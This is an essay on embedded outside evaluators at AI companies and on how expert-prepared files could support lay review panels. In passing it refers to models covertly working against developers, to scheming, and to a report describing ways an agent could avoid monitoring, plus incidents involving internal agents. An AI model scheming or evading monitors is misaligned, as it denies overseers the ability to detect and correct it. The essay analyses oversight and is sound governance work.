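If panel members can refuse files or leave, those who find the material hardest to read will probably be the first to do so. Those who remain may be less disturbed by violent talk, and perhaps slower to see it as a threat. A panel that began as a fair sample of the public could stop being one within a year. The organizers could record which members decline which files, and fill each empty seat by a new lottery among people with a similar background to the member who left.

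## The outside experts AI companies admit today

Most of the outside experts AI companies have begun to admit are researchers who test whether AI models behave as their developers intend. Some now work in the companies' offices, and the industry calls them "embedded" evaluators or assessors.

Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

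Avani Desai, who runs an audit firm, points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter standards, but she is right that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

### METR at Anthropic

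Anthropic went first. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The METR staff have company equipment and a workspace, and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

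Anthropic chooses experts because some safety information would help criminals or competitors if published. Experts can read the secret material and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic wants these evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money or operations.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say which of them depended on the missing evidence, but readers still cannot check the reasoning for themselves.

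METR used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

There are also signs that outside reviewers influence companies. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote in May that it expected the company to change the public version. It published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated the changes. If Anthropic made them, outsiders can compare the dated documents to see what changed after METR commented. That comparison would be better evidence of influence than the adoption rates that DeepMind and Meta's Oversight Board published.

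### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations have separate tasks and limits.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, a safety lab | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, records of models' flagged behaviour, and some staff |
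| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | How good OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour are | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | What happens inside models during training | Model internals |

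The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Its September principles had already included a request for time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that hackers could exploit, but much less sense for an unfair ban.

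Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms. The work lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which would show readers what information it lacked. The Oversight Board's members had no such list of requests and refusals when Facebook first told them about cross-check.

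Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the pilot's terms on publication. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

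Critics think these terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the Nightingale group that found the agents' posts on the German wiki, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI fired this autumn, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

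The rule about employees matters because the size of Meta's cross-check program came out only when an employee leaked it. An OpenAI employee with something similar to report could not tell Apollo privately.

### Models' records and users' records

The published terms concern the behavior of models rather than users. OpenAI's list of resources for assessors covers models, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, documentation, and discussions with researchers. The "flagged behaviors" that Apollo will examine are things a model did during training or internal use. None of these terms gives assessors the files of people OpenAI has banned or reported to the police.

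METR's published work at Anthropic doesn't deal with users' chats either. Access like an employee's doesn't necessarily include those chats, because only a few authorised employees can trace a flagged conversation back to an account.

Incident files consist of transcripts and monitoring records. Outside experts have already examined at least one incident from the inside, when two outside evaluators investigated the Hugging Face attack with Korbak as their contact. Outside review is still limited, because METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as those involved in the Medicare breach and the hospital data download. If Transluce found a similar case during its pilot, it could tell OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee but not the public.

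Proposals for stronger assessment mostly have the same focus. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising concerns. It proposes that every developer start with the monitoring of internal agents, security controls on those agents, and model alignment, which means whether a model pursues what its developers intend. These are sensible priorities for preventing another incident like Hugging Face, but they would not have brought the Tumbler Ridge account to anyone's attention.

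The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much.

### Advisers, directors and trustees

Three other bodies have some say over these companies, but as far as their public terms show, none routinely reads misuse or incident files.

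OpenAI set up its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, with eight specialists in subjects such as psychology and psychiatry. The council advises OpenAI, which said at the outset that it remained responsible for its own decisions. In an April post on community safety, OpenAI credited the council with helping on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact for the company to notify if the adult may need support. The mental health and behavioural experts who advise OpenAI on difficult referrals are probably the specialists closest to the misuse files. OpenAI does not explain whether they are outsiders, whether they read whole conversations or whether staff can overrule them.

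The Safety and Security Committee has much more power. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and OpenAI said in 2024 that it could delay a model's release over safety concerns. Transluce can appeal to the committee over access or redactions and will give it complete, unredacted findings, so it will know more about incidents than the public. But its members are directors with duties to the organisation, and a committee that decides on releases is unlikely to review whether an individual teenager should have been banned.

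Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Yoshino and Lemos criticise, is even further removed from the files. Its trustees could appoint directors who want outsiders to review bans and referrals, but that is a slow and imprecise way to correct a mistaken referral.

### Why leave it to experts, and why not

Technical depth is the best argument for experts. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Finding such problems means searching training records for behaviour that the company's own software missed. METR had already done something like this at OpenAI. Its October 2026 report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describes several ways an agent could avoid monitoring and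 says that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. No panel of ordinary residents would have found those gaps. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run for its most capable models, though the Hugging Face breach was also pushing it to do so.

Experts working inside a company can also review records quickly. A resident assessor might have read the Medicare record weeks before OpenAI told Australia. But they can do this only while they are there, and a six-week pilot leaves most of the year uncovered.

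Companies also trust experts more with secrets. Assessors can accept background checks and bans on working for competitors, and they have a professional reputation to lose. Anthropic's heavy redactions suggest that companies give evaluators much more freedom in what they read than in what they publish.

One argument against relying on these outside experts is that there are so few of them. METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on testing training methods meant to stop models from scheming, and will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages scheming. Apollo is well informed because of that work, but also has a stake in the answer. According to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks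 the arrangement looks like contract work.

The companies also choose which experts to admit and what to show them. An organisation that expects to negotiate a larger assessment next year, as Transluce does, has a reason to be tactful now. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund assessors, which would weaken that incentive. Apollo Research itself warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

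The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes the more radical objection that evaluations make sense only if regulations force companies to act on them, and that they draw effort away from passing such regulations. NPR reported that METR's November report on Anthropic led to calls for new regulation, which is some evidence against the second claim.

Even with better access and funding, the assessors would have no mandate from anyone harmed. Families in Tumbler Ridge had no part in choosing them. Skill at detecting deceptive models also doesn't qualify someone to make the value judgement in a referral. Transluce acknowledges a similar limit in its own work, writing that embedded assessments "cannot supplant" other forms of public accountability.

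### Experts prepare the file, lay members judge it

Outside experts and lay members could divide the work. Suppose a company overrules an employee who wanted to report a user to the police. An outside expert with full access reads the original conversation and the internal discussion, removes identifying details, and writes a short note. In it, the expert estimates the danger and explains the reasons and uncertainty behind the estimate, but gives no opinion on what the company should have done. Lay members read the note and the edited conversation, then decide whether the company followed its rule and whether the rule is a good one. The company has to reply in writing.

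For an incident, the expert would explain what the agent did and what the company knew on each date. Lay members would then judge whether the company told the victim soon enough.

Today's assessors could prepare incident files, but most misuse files instead need threat assessment specialists, clinicians who know how troubled teenagers talk, and someone skilled at anonymising text.

The division between the panel's values and the experts' estimates is also less clear than it seems. Suppose the panel decides that the company should call the police whenever the chance of an attack is at least 1 in 100. One psychiatrist reads a file and puts the chance at 1 in 50, while another puts it at 1 in 300. The panel's values are the same, but the company would call the police on the first estimate and not on the second, so whoever picks the psychiatrist in effect decides the case.

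A panel can limit this by getting two estimates for some files from experts who haven't seen each other's work. If both estimates fall on the same side of the threshold, the choice of expert didn't matter. If they fall on opposite sides, members have to decide how to act when experts disagree, which is again a question of values.

Experts can also steer the panel by leaving things out. At NICE, analysts arrived with a draft and lay members seldom changed it. The panel should therefore write the rules for selecting files itself. For a few files chosen at random, it should also read the full conversation in a closed room to check that the notes are fair. The experts could answer questions and leave before the members deliberate.

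The panel would also depend on the company because its experts do. If the company can reject an expert or refuse a request for documents, the lay members lose that expert's advice or those documents too, and may not know it. The panel could reduce this risk by hiring its own specialists, as DeepMind's reviewers did, and publishing every refusal, as Transluce plans to.

If an expert needs two hours to read, anonymise and annotate each file, preparing 300 files would take 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work, before any lay member opened one. The panel could reserve full preparation for overruled recommendations and close calls, and edit routine files more lightly.

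A mixed panel makes it easy to avoid blame. After a bad decision, the experts could say that they only estimated the risk, the lay members that they relied on the estimate, and the company that it followed the panel. The company should remain responsible for each decision, and the expert's note, the panel's vote and the company's reply should be recorded with their dates.
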